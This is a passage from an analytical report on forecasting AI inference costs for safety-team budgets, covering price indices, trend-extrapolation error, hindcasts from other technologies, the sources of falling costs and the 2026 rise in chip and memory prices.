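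| Quality-adjusted average, text models (OECD) | 2.0 | $24,000 |
| Quality-adjusted average (Zhu) | 1.7 | $36,000 |
| Each model's own price (Zhu) | 1.07 | $87,000 |

A single estimate is also very uncertain. Zhu's interval for the quality-adjusted average implies a cost after two years of anywhere from $17,000 to $80,000.

A buyer who can switch to any adequate model should budget for the price of the cheapest one. A team that uses a model to grade transcripts can do this if it regularly tests cheaper replacements and adopts those that pass. Many buyers don't. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms use a single model in any given month, and that most of the others put over 90% of their usage on one model. Openly available models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet they account for less than 30% of tokens. Either customers are passing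 up large savings or the benchmarks leave out qualities they care about. A team that rarely switches should not assume in its budget that it will always use the cheapest adequate model.

A buyer who must keep using a particular model should budget from that model's own price, and the matched-model index is the best general guide to that price. For example, an evaluator who has to test a specific model saves nothing when a cheaper rival launches.

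The quality-adjusted average suits a buyer who uses a broad mix of models and replaces them at about the same pace as the rest of the market. Even for that buyer, a fall in the average may mean better models at the same price, which leaves the bill unchanged. To save money, the buyer has to accept models no better than last year's.

Many safety teams need more than one rate of price decline. Suppose a team spends $60,000 a year running a subject model and $40,000 on graders it can replace freely. If the subject model's price falls by 7% a year and the cost of grading falls 13-fold each year, the annual total after two years is about $52,000, almost all of it for the subject model. Applying the factor of 13 to the whole budget would give about $600.

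## How far ahead a cost trend can be projected

All the two-year budgets above assume that costs will keep falling at about the present rate, which is the second premise of the argument for shrinking budgets. The record of AI costs is too short to test that premise, but researchers have tested the same assumption on dozens of older technologies by hindcasting. They take the data up to some past date, extend the trend, and compare the forecast with what happened next. The results show roughly how wrong such forecasts tend to be.

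### Falling with time or with production

Most forecasts of technology costs use one of two rules. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *y* is the natural logarithm of unit cost and *x* the natural logarithm of cumulative production, the two laws are

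*Moore: yearly change in y = μ*

*Wright: yearly change in y = ω × yearly change in x*

When cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate *r*, Wright's law gives *μ = ωr*, and the two laws make the same forecast. For solar modules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates an *ω* of −0.38, meaning that cost fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year in logs, or about 37%. Their product is −0.121, a fall of about 11% a year, which matches the yearly decline in the cost data.

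Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts if production growth changes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reports that the industry's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If AI output had grown at that rate throughout the period when costs fell 13-fold a year, each doubling of cumulative output would have cut costs by 69%. If growth then slowed to one doubling a year, Wright's law would predict a 3.2-fold annual fall in cost, while Moore's law would still predict a 13-fold fall.

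Capacity is only a rough proxy for output, and falling costs may be a cause of rising output as well as a result. Lafond and colleagues point out that a lower price can increase production if customers respond by buying more. A slowdown in AI use might then come after a slowdown in price cuts, too late to warn a planner.

### Forecasts of 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast the later years, and repeated this for different starting years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign that it was fitting noise. Error size varied about ten times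 as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of formula matters much less than how predictable the technology is.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested only Moore's law. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used six years of data at a time to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this. Forecasts based on a longer history were more accurate.

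Lafond and colleagues then compared the two laws on 51 of these technologies. For Wright's law they used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have had, but its forecasts were still only slightly better. Cumulative production usually grows smoothly even when annual production is erratic, so it adds little information beyond the date.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each period it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

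*yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ*

The shocks *nₜ* average zero and have a standard deviation of *K*. Each period starts where the last one ended, so a shock shifts all later values and forecast errors accumulate.

A forecaster who has seen *m* past changes takes their average, *μ̂*, as the estimate of the drift. The forecast for *τ* periods ahead is today's value plus *μ̂τ*. The actual value will be today's value plus *μτ* plus all the shocks in between, so the forecast error is

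*τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ future shocks)*

If the shocks are independent, the sum of *τ* of them has a variance of *τK²*. The average of *m* past changes has a variance of *K²/m*, and multiplying the average by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ²*. Past shocks tell the forecaster nothing about future ones, so the two variances add up to

*K²(τ + τ²/m)*

The benchmark record for AI covers about 12 quarters. For a forecast eight quarters ahead, with an assumed *K* of 0.3 per quarter, the variance is 0.09 × (8 + 64/12), or 1.2, and the standard deviation is about 1.1. Because the forecast is of the logarithm of cost, an error of 1.1 means the cost is off by a factor of *e*^1.1, or about 3.

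For a $100,000 workload whose cost falls 13-fold a year, the range within one standard deviation of the $600 forecast is $200 to $1,800. The true cost would fall outside that range about a third of the time. A 95% interval would run from about $70 to $5,100.

In this example, future shocks contribute 8 of the 13.3 units in the bracket, and uncertainty about the drift contributes 5.3. The two contributions are equal when the forecast period is as long as the historical record. For longer forecasts, most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate of decline.

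### Bursts, volatility and chosen benchmarks

Correlated shocks build up more than independent ones, which partly cancel out. If each shock has a variance of *K²*, the sum of eight independent shocks has a variance of 8*K²*, whereas the sum of eight identical shocks has a variance of 64*K²*. In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula for independent changes predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched these errors by assuming that each period's change also includes 0.63 of the previous period's shock.

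With that correction, the two-year error in the example grows from a factor of 3 to a factor of 4.3. Lafond and colleagues use a weaker correlation of 0.19 in their model of Wright's law, which would give a factor of 3.5. Both correlations come from annual data on other technologies, so the correlation in quarterly AI prices could differ. The table shows one standard deviation either way, with *m* = 12 and *K* = 0.3.

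| Forecast horizon | Error factor, independent changes | Error factor, correlation of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 5 years | 8.9 | 19 |

The assumed *K* of 0.3 may also be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology's cost falls, the more erratic the fall is. Extending their two fitted curves to a 13-fold annual decline gives *K* values of about 0.5 and 1.0 per quarter. This is a long extrapolation, because the fastest decline in their data, for DNA sequencing, was only about 2.3-fold a year. But if *K* were 0.5, the two-year error would be a factor of 6 even with independent changes.

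The cost of a single task can be especially erratic. Tom's Hardware notes that costs on FrontierMath barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of the year, while costs on the mock AIME competition fell more steadily. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, the natural log of the price fell by 1.6 in a day, more than five times the assumed *K*.

Choosing a benchmark after seeing its results biases the forecast as well as adding uncertainty. Suppose that costs on five benchmarks fall at the same underlying rate, with independent shocks and a *K* of 0.3. Over 12 quarters, the steepest of the five measured trends will, by chance, overstate the underlying rate of decline by about 0.1 per quarter on average. An analyst who picks that benchmark and projects its trend eight quarters ahead will underestimate the cost by a factor of about 2.2.

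The interval also assumes that the analyst has measured the right quantity. Using a decline factor of 5 instead of 13 raises the two-year forecast nearly sevenfold, more than one standard deviation at that horizon in either column of the table.

### New and old capabilities

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given AI capability falls more slowly over time, with the quarterly decline shrinking from 66% to 32% over two years. A random walk with drift doesn't fit this pattern, because its expected decline is the same every quarter. Two safety tasks that cost the same today can therefore need quite different forecasts.

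Suppose that each task costs $100,000 a year. A model first managed one of them this quarter and the other two years ago.

| Assumption | Cost of the task after two years |
|---|---|
| New capability, initial rate continues | $18 |
| New capability, rate slows steadily as measured | $290 |
| Average decline factor of 13 | $600 |
| Two-year-old capability, rate stays at 32% a quarter | $4,600 |
| Two-year-old capability, logarithmic rate halves again | $9,900 |

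The last row is a guess, since few capabilities are old enough to show what happens after two years. It may still be the more cautious choice for a team whose graders do work that models have been able to do for some time. The average factor of 13 would be too optimistic for that team by a factor of 8 to 17, and slightly pessimistic for a team that has only just found a model able to do the job.

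A team that has just found the first adequate model for a task has no price history for that task, so it has to estimate the drift in its forecast from other tasks. The formula's *m* counts changes in the series being forecast and doesn't account for the risk that the price for this task will follow a different trend.

### Other technologies, and what their averages leave out

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of AI has fallen faster than the cost of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing. Roodman and Bye give the differences as multiples. For example, the cost of AI has fallen four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing. These multiples appear to compare logarithmic rates, which would fit Tom's Hardware's figure of a hundredfold fall in lithium battery prices between 1991 and 2024. The annual rates below are based on that reading.

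| Technology | AI's rate as a multiple | Implied annual decline factor | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 13 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Computing, to 2001 | 6 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 1.15 | 13% |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 54 | 1.05 | 5% |

The comparison covers a few years of AI prices but decades of prices for the other technologies. A long average can hide short periods when prices fell much faster, and the decline in AI prices may slow as the technology ages. The comparison also depends on when each series ends, and Tom's Hardware notes that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973.

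Electricity prices had fallen steadily for a century by 1973, and extending that trend for another ten years would have meant forecasting a further 38% fall after inflation. Instead, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and electricity prices in the United States rose faster than general inflation into the early 1980s, a reversal that could not have been predicted from the earlier trend.

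Solar modules went through a milder interruption. Their price fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, but in the 2000s a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells, pushed prices above the trend for several years. Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived, and the 2013 price shows they were right. But a buyer with a two- or three-year budget could have reached the end of it before the trend resumed. Partly because of this episode, Farmer and Lafond's forecast from 2013 gave about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030.

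Battery packs had a shorter setback in 2022, when the average price rose by about 7% as lithium and other materials became more expensive. In both cases the technology was still improving, but not fast enough to offset the rising price of an input.

Nuclear power is an example of a lasting reversal. The cost of electricity from new American plants rose by a factor of two or three over several decades. Construction costs also rose in France, although Wright's law implies they should have fallen as the country built dozens of reactors to standardised designs. Experts did no better than trend lines might have. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades.

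Farmer and Lafond excluded nuclear power and 12 other technologies from their hindcasts because the full record showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time would not have had that full record. The hindcasts measure how well trends continue among the 53 remaining technologies, which kept improving overall, so they probably understate the risk of a lasting reversal. The excluded share, 13 out of 66, isn't a sensible estimate of the chance that AI costs will stop falling, because the excluded technologies include crude oil, maize and petrol.

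### A forecast for a two-year budget

A numerical cost forecast for a supporting model, such as a grader, can reasonably extend about two years. AI cost data covers about three years. Costs fall more slowly as a capability ages, but this slowdown has been observed only over a capability's first two years. By the third year, one standard deviation in the forecast is a factor of 4 to 7.

To project costs up to two years ahead, a team can start from the rate of decline for capabilities of a similar age and use the wider error estimate, with a correlation of 0.63. The figures below are for a task that costs $100,000 a year today and that models could first do two years ago. They are based on costs falling 32% a quarter and a *K* of 0.3.

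| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $21,000 | $4,600 |
| 80% interval | $6,800 to $67,000 | $710 to $29,000 |

If the assumptions hold, the cost has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the top of each interval. A team that can't easily raise more money should therefore plan on $67,000 for the first year and $29,000 for the second. The central forecasts are too low for this purpose because the cost is as likely to end up above them as below.

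The top of the interval depends heavily on *K*. If *K* is 0.5, the upper limit after two years is about $100,000, the same as today's cost. Today's cost is therefore a sensible worst case, provided the current model stays on sale at its current price. For the third year onwards, the team can use the second-year figure of $29,000 as a placeholder and replace it as new prices come in. Refitting the trend every quarter also helps the team spot a stall early. Under these assumptions, two quarters without any fall would leave the cost more than twice the central forecast.

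## What has made AI cheaper, and where each source runs out

The price of a given AI capability falls because chips improve, developers find ways to do the same work with less computing, and competition reduces profit margins. These effects multiply, so if chips cut the price by a factor of 1.5 in a year, better algorithms by 3 and competition by 2, the price falls by a factor of 9. A trend line fitted to the overall price can't show that one of these causes is about to run out.

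### Separating chips, algorithms and margins

*The Price of Progress* tries to measure the causes separately. It calculates the cost of running a benchmark from model prices and Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used. The prices are snapshots from April 2024 to November 2025, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The token counts cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME competition, and SWE-bench Verified (a set of software engineering tasks). GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

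The main analysis drops any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. For the rest, it fits the equation

*log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂t + ε*

where *t* is the date in years, *logit(score)* is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and *ε* is again the unexplained part. The coefficient *β₂* is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score, so the annual decline factor is *e* to the power −*β₂*. It came to 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on the mock AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The 90% interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from 0.7 to 32, so costs there may even have risen.

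Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so hosts can't easily charge much more than their costs. Restricting the analysis to open models therefore removes most of the effect of shrinking margins. The paper then divides out the yearly improvement in hardware and attributes the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data.

| Annual decline factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
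|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Due to shrinking margins (all models ÷ open models) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Due to chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Due to algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The estimate for algorithms is about 3 on both benchmarks, but shrinking margins explain 9% of the decline on GPQA Diamond and 37% on the mock AIME, measured on a logarithmic scale. That part of the decline has to end because, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the analysis, competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level.

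### How well the subtraction holds up

The hardware step seems to contain a small error. The paper divides by 1.43, which is right if the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. But according to the title of the Epoch AI source it cites, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the estimate for algorithms to about 3.6, and using Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 lowers it to 3.1, but neither changes the conclusion.

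The choice of models matters much more. When the analysis includes every open model, the factor for algorithms drops to 1.9 on the mock AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. A factor below 1 means costs rose. The paper suggests that many developers are aiming for speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't measure. The figure of 3 therefore describes only the best offers on the market. Even for those models, the 90% intervals run from about 1.4 to 8.

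The earlier version of the analysis uses mid-2025 prices for both old and new models. All of them ran on the hardware of that time, so the hardware step isn't needed. Comparing the cheapest open models within bands of scores on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, gave an average decline factor of about 12. A regression on a wider set of models gave 3 to 4. Gundlach and colleagues also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. If that continues, monitors that read long transcripts and write short verdicts will get cheaper faster than automated attackers that write a lot.

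*The Price of Progress* supports its estimate of a factor of 3 a year with an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. But that gain took two years, so it works out to a factor of only about 1.8 a year.

### Chips improve steadily on average, but in jumps

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing performance each year (90% interval 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

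The average rate looks durable. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's P100 from 2016, which also works out at 49% a year. But a two-year budget could still fall entirely within a flat stretch between chip generations.

Epoch AI based its figure on the purchase price of the chip alone and the performance on its specification sheet. It also multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number the chip handles, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long counts as no better. But a company that uses such a chip to run its models with shorter numbers saves money. An analyst who divides out the 49% would credit that saving to algorithms, even though it required a new chip.

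Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs agents, which need a lot of memory for their long histories. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, Epoch AI, 2026) proposes an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored history and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

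The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for agents mentioned earlier comes from this index. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the peak 8-bit arithmetic of all AI chips sold to date grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, to mid-2026. Much of that growth came from companies buying more chips, which doesn't make any single run cheaper. But capacity for agents grew 1.8 times as much as arithmetic did, so teams that run agents may have gained more from new chips than the 49% suggests.

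The next generation of chips will probably bring a smaller gain. In the index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, from the previous generation, but the coming Vera Rubin chip has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. These figures are modelled, and when Epoch AI checked them on Kimi K3, an open model, a GB300 handled about half the predicted load.

Nvidia's own claims are much larger. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports a cost per token up to 35 times lower on the GB300 than on the previous generation for uses that need very fast replies. A safety team that can leave its tests running overnight may save much less. In the same article, the GB300's advantage over the slightly older GB200 on long coding tasks is at most 1.5-fold.

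Chip prices could also fall without any technical progress. Nvidia's gross margin is 75% (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, 2026), so on average its products sell for about four times their direct cost.

### Cheaper ways to run a model

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory and do arithmetic with each one. Parameters are numbers set during training, and the active ones are those used for a given token. The cost of a token therefore depends mainly on the number of active parameters and the cost of processing each one.

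A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few, which reduces the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, routes each token to 8 of 256. Switching from a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, gives a large one-time saving. After that, developers can save more this way only by making the model sparser, and *The Price of Progress* suggests that experts stop being useful below a certain size. In the paper's data, dense models were still the cheapest way to reach low scores.

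Quantisation lowers precision by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data the chip has to read by a factor of four. Going from 4 bits to 1 would cut it by another factor of four, but the method can't go below 1 bit.

Batching lowers the cost per request because a chip that serves 50 requests together reads each parameter once instead of 50 times. The saving stops growing when the chip has no spare capacity for arithmetic, because extra requests then make everyone wait longer. Small hosts without enough traffic to fill a batch can't get the full saving.

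Caching stores the results of processing text the model has already read. The 20-step agent described earlier reads 420,000 tokens in total, of which only 40,000 are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the agent's input costs as much as 78,000 tokens at the normal price, a 5.4-fold saving. Even if cached tokens were free, the saving could not exceed 10.5-fold, because the new tokens would still cost the normal price.

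In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. If the large model accepts four predictions and adds a token of its own, one pass produces five tokens, which would otherwise take five passes. The gain depends on how often the predictions are right, so it is largest on predictable text.

Shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens in a response, and it caused the almost ninefold fall in token use on FrontierMath between o4-mini and GPT-5.2. The savings are limited because the model still has to write the answer. In the sample response from OpenAI described earlier, removing all the reasoning would cut the output about sevenfold.

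Each of these methods gives a one-off gain, although companies may take years to get all of it. Byrnes (2026) makes this point about engineering optimisations in general in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that they might speed up a hasty first version of a system 20-fold, and perhaps speed up a system that engineers have already worked on for months 3-fold, but that these gains can't keep multiplying year after year.

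New chips partly restart the process because engineers have to optimise for them again. Nvidia claims that better software alone made the GB200 up to five times faster in four months on work that needs quick replies. Published figures for large training runs suggest that much of this effort only keeps pace with the hardware. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected five such figures from 2019 to 2025. The chips ran at between 30% and 55% of their peak speed, with no clear upward trend.

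### Distillation and the dispute over algorithmic progress

Distilling large models into small ones is harder to class as a one-off gain. Byrnes proposes that it is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. One commenter objected that distillation helps only when developers first adopt it, and that small models should then improve only as fast as the large models they imitate.

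Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling. Suppose one developer distils a large model into a small one with 100 billion parameters. Later, another developer distils a stronger large model into one with 40 billion parameters. Because its teacher was better, the newer small model gets the same score with 60% fewer parameters to run. The commenter largely accepted this. If Byrnes is right, a long pause in building stronger models would also slow the fall in the price of old capabilities.

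Most of the debate about algorithmic progress concerns the cost of training. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and engineering were making training about four times more efficient each year. Byrnes thinks this counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, its chips may drop from 60% to 40% of their peak speed until engineers bring them back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while also counting the new chips in full, exaggerates the progress.

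Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests that hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm it, and he says he is far from an expert on the subject.

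*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues removed key innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and found that together they explained a factor of less than 10. Other innovations described in the literature explained a further factor of less than 10. Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows, above all the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

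For small models, the total was less than 100-fold in 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Commenters on Byrnes's post objected that the experiments were too small to reveal some benefits and left out many recent techniques. One of the researchers replied that those techniques came after the period studied. The result matters for safety budgets because graders and monitors are often small models. It suggests that small models have improved quickly in recent years mainly by learning from large ones, which fits Byrnes's account of distillation.

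Estimates are much higher when they measure how much less training compute later models need to match an earlier model's score. For 2023 to 2025, these estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. They include the effects of distillation, better data and tuning to benchmarks. They are also unstable, with rates for individual score levels ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

Someone who only runs a model also saves less than the fall in training compute suggests. *The Price of Progress* uses the rule that parameter count grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a 16- to 60-fold fall in training compute would cut parameter count, and therefore the cost per token, by a factor of only 4 to 8. That range is above the paper's estimate of 3 but within its uncertainty. The rule is approximate, especially for small models that developers train for unusually long.

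### The technical floors

Three of the limits above put a rough ceiling on the remaining savings. Suppose a grader has 40 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, and its chips run at 40% of their peak speed. If the smallest model able to do the job has 4 billion parameters, shrinking the model can save at most a factor of 10. Going down to 1 bit per parameter could save another factor of 4, and running the chips at full speed another factor of 2.5. The combined saving is then at most a factor of 100.

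A real system is unlikely to reach all three limits. Even if one did, the savings from sources other than chips would run out in about two and a half years, assuming costs fell tenfold a year and chips contributed a factor of 1.5. The minimum size is the least certain of the three numbers. A team can't know it in advance, but it is probably higher for automated attackers, which act as agents, than for graders.

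The cost of some old capabilities may already be close to its minimum. On GPQA Diamond, *The Price of Progress* found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which is not much faster than chips improve. One possible reason is that the models in the lowest band have little cost left to cut. Another is that they were never expensive enough for competition to lower their prices much.

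The cost of capabilities near the frontier can probably fall further before reaching a floor. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let small models quickly match today's strongest ones, and thinks a shortage of computing power may lead companies to work harder on efficiency.

Electricity also limits how far costs can fall. Suppose a chip rents for $1.50 an hour and, with cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity costs 12 cents an hour, or 8% of the rent. Even if everything else became free, the cost per token would fall only 12.5-fold unless each token also needed less energy. At present, the chip accounts for much more of the cost than the power it uses.

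### If only chips keep improving

The table shows how the cost of a $100,000-a-year workload changes as the sources of the decline run out. It uses 1.49 for chips, 3 for all algorithmic gains, and 1.3 for the slower progress Byrnes sees in learning algorithms, assuming running costs would fall at the same rate as training costs.

| What still lowers the cost | Annual decline factor | Time for a hundredfold fall | Cost after two years |
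|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the top of the 5 to 10 range | 10 | 2 years | $1,000 |
| Chips and all algorithmic gains | 4.5 | 3.1 years | $5,000 |
| Chips and learning algorithms | 1.9 | 7 years | $27,000 |
| Chips only | 1.49 | 11.5 years | $45,000 |

If better chips were the only source of savings, the hundredfold fall in cost would take 9 to 15 years, based on Epoch AI's interval for chip progress. If performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year over the two years, as it did in the flat period before mid-2024, the workload would still cost $89,000.

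The factor of 4.5, which assumes that margins shrink no further, is close to the 4.7 that Roodman and Bye found for capabilities two years after a model first reached them. The two figures come from different data and may agree by chance, but they fit Roodman and Bye's suggestion that new capabilities carry a temporary premium, after which only technical progress would lower the price. If so, a team whose graders do long-established work should expect a factor of at most 4.5, falling towards 1.5 as the one-off savings run out.

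## How prices could rise: scarcity, ended subsidies and withdrawn models

Chips and algorithms determine what it costs to run a model, but sellers set the price, and buyers can end up paying more even as the technology improves. Chips may run short, a provider may stop selling at a loss, or the cheapest adequate model may be withdrawn. Some of these events raise the price once, while others slow its decline for as long as they last.

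### A higher level or a slower rate

Suppose an event multiplies the price by *L* and the annual decline factor *r* stays the same. The price in year *t* is then

*p(t) = L × p(0) / rᵗ*

and it takes log *L* / log *r* years to fall back to where it started. The table shows the effect of a doubling (*L* = 2) on a workload that costs $100,000 today, using three of the decline factors from the previous section.

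| Annual decline factor | Delay | Cost after two years, no doubling | Cost after two years, with doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 months | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 4.5 | 5.5 months | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 1.49 (chips only) | 21 months | $45,000 | $90,000 |

A slower rate of decline causes a larger forecasting error than a one-time doubling in price, because the error grows each year instead of staying at a factor of 2. If *r* drops from 10 to 2, the workload costs $25,000 after two years, which is 25 times the original forecast, and after three years it costs 125 times the forecast. One flat quarter is consistent with either change, so a planner has to find out why prices stopped falling.

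### Scarce chips and memory

The rent on an AI chip normally falls as newer chips arrive, but in 2026 most rents rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, though it also sells rental data and helps arrange deals. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives figures from another tracker, Ornn Data, up to late October, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) follows advertised prices over two years.

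| Chips | Period | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 |
| H100 (Ornn, in Asianet Newsable) | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| B200 (same) | same | +120% |
| H200 (same) | same | +160% |
| Released 2024 or later (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | $2.12 to $5.45 |
| Released 2020 to 2023 (same) | same | $1.35 to $1.60 |
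| Older (same) | same | $1.77 to $1.06 |

Advertised prices can be well above what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's medians also depend on which chips are listed each month, so some of the rise for the newest group may come from more expensive models joining it. The fall for the oldest group still matters to safety teams, because a small grader may run well on an old chip.

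SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots, and to the popularity of open models. Expensive memory then pushed up server prices, and some operators delayed or dropped new installations. Labs renewed their contracts for old chips, which kept those chips off the market. Rental firms ordered early to avoid further price increases, which tightened supply again.

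Rent increases on this scale can cancel most of a year's technical progress. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing a task needs by two-thirds in a year. If chips also improve at their usual rate, the task's cost falls by 78%. If the company hosting the model instead pays 35% more for the same H100s, the cost falls by 55%. If it pays 160% more for the same H200s, the cost falls by only 13%. Rising rents may be one reason Zhu's quality-adjusted index stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026.

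Hosts of open models will probably be the first to pass on higher GPU rents, because their margins are already thin. Labs sign contracts for four or five years, so they start paying higher rents later. A team that rents chips directly pays the higher rent immediately. The 1,800 GPU-hours of one MLE-Bench evaluation would have cost $3,060 on H100s at the October 2025 contract price and $4,230 at the March price.

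Memory prices have risen even more steeply. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of DRAM, the working memory in servers, were heading for four and five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Figures for the second half of the year differ. The research firm TrendForce forecast rises of 13–18% in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026), and 10–15% in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), which together make 24–36%. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* gives rises of about 40% and 20% for the same quarters, or 68% together.

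DRAM price increases are expected to slow during 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast quarterly increases that shrink from 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 to 0–5% in the last. Compounded, these would leave DRAM prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. If that forecast is right, memory prices will settle at a much higher level and then stop slowing the decline in AI costs.

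Changes in supply could make this forecast wrong. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, sees shipments still growing, according to udn's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. The same article reports that nearly half of DRAM purchases fall under long-term contracts with price caps, so a renewed shortage would raise prices most for buyers without such contracts.

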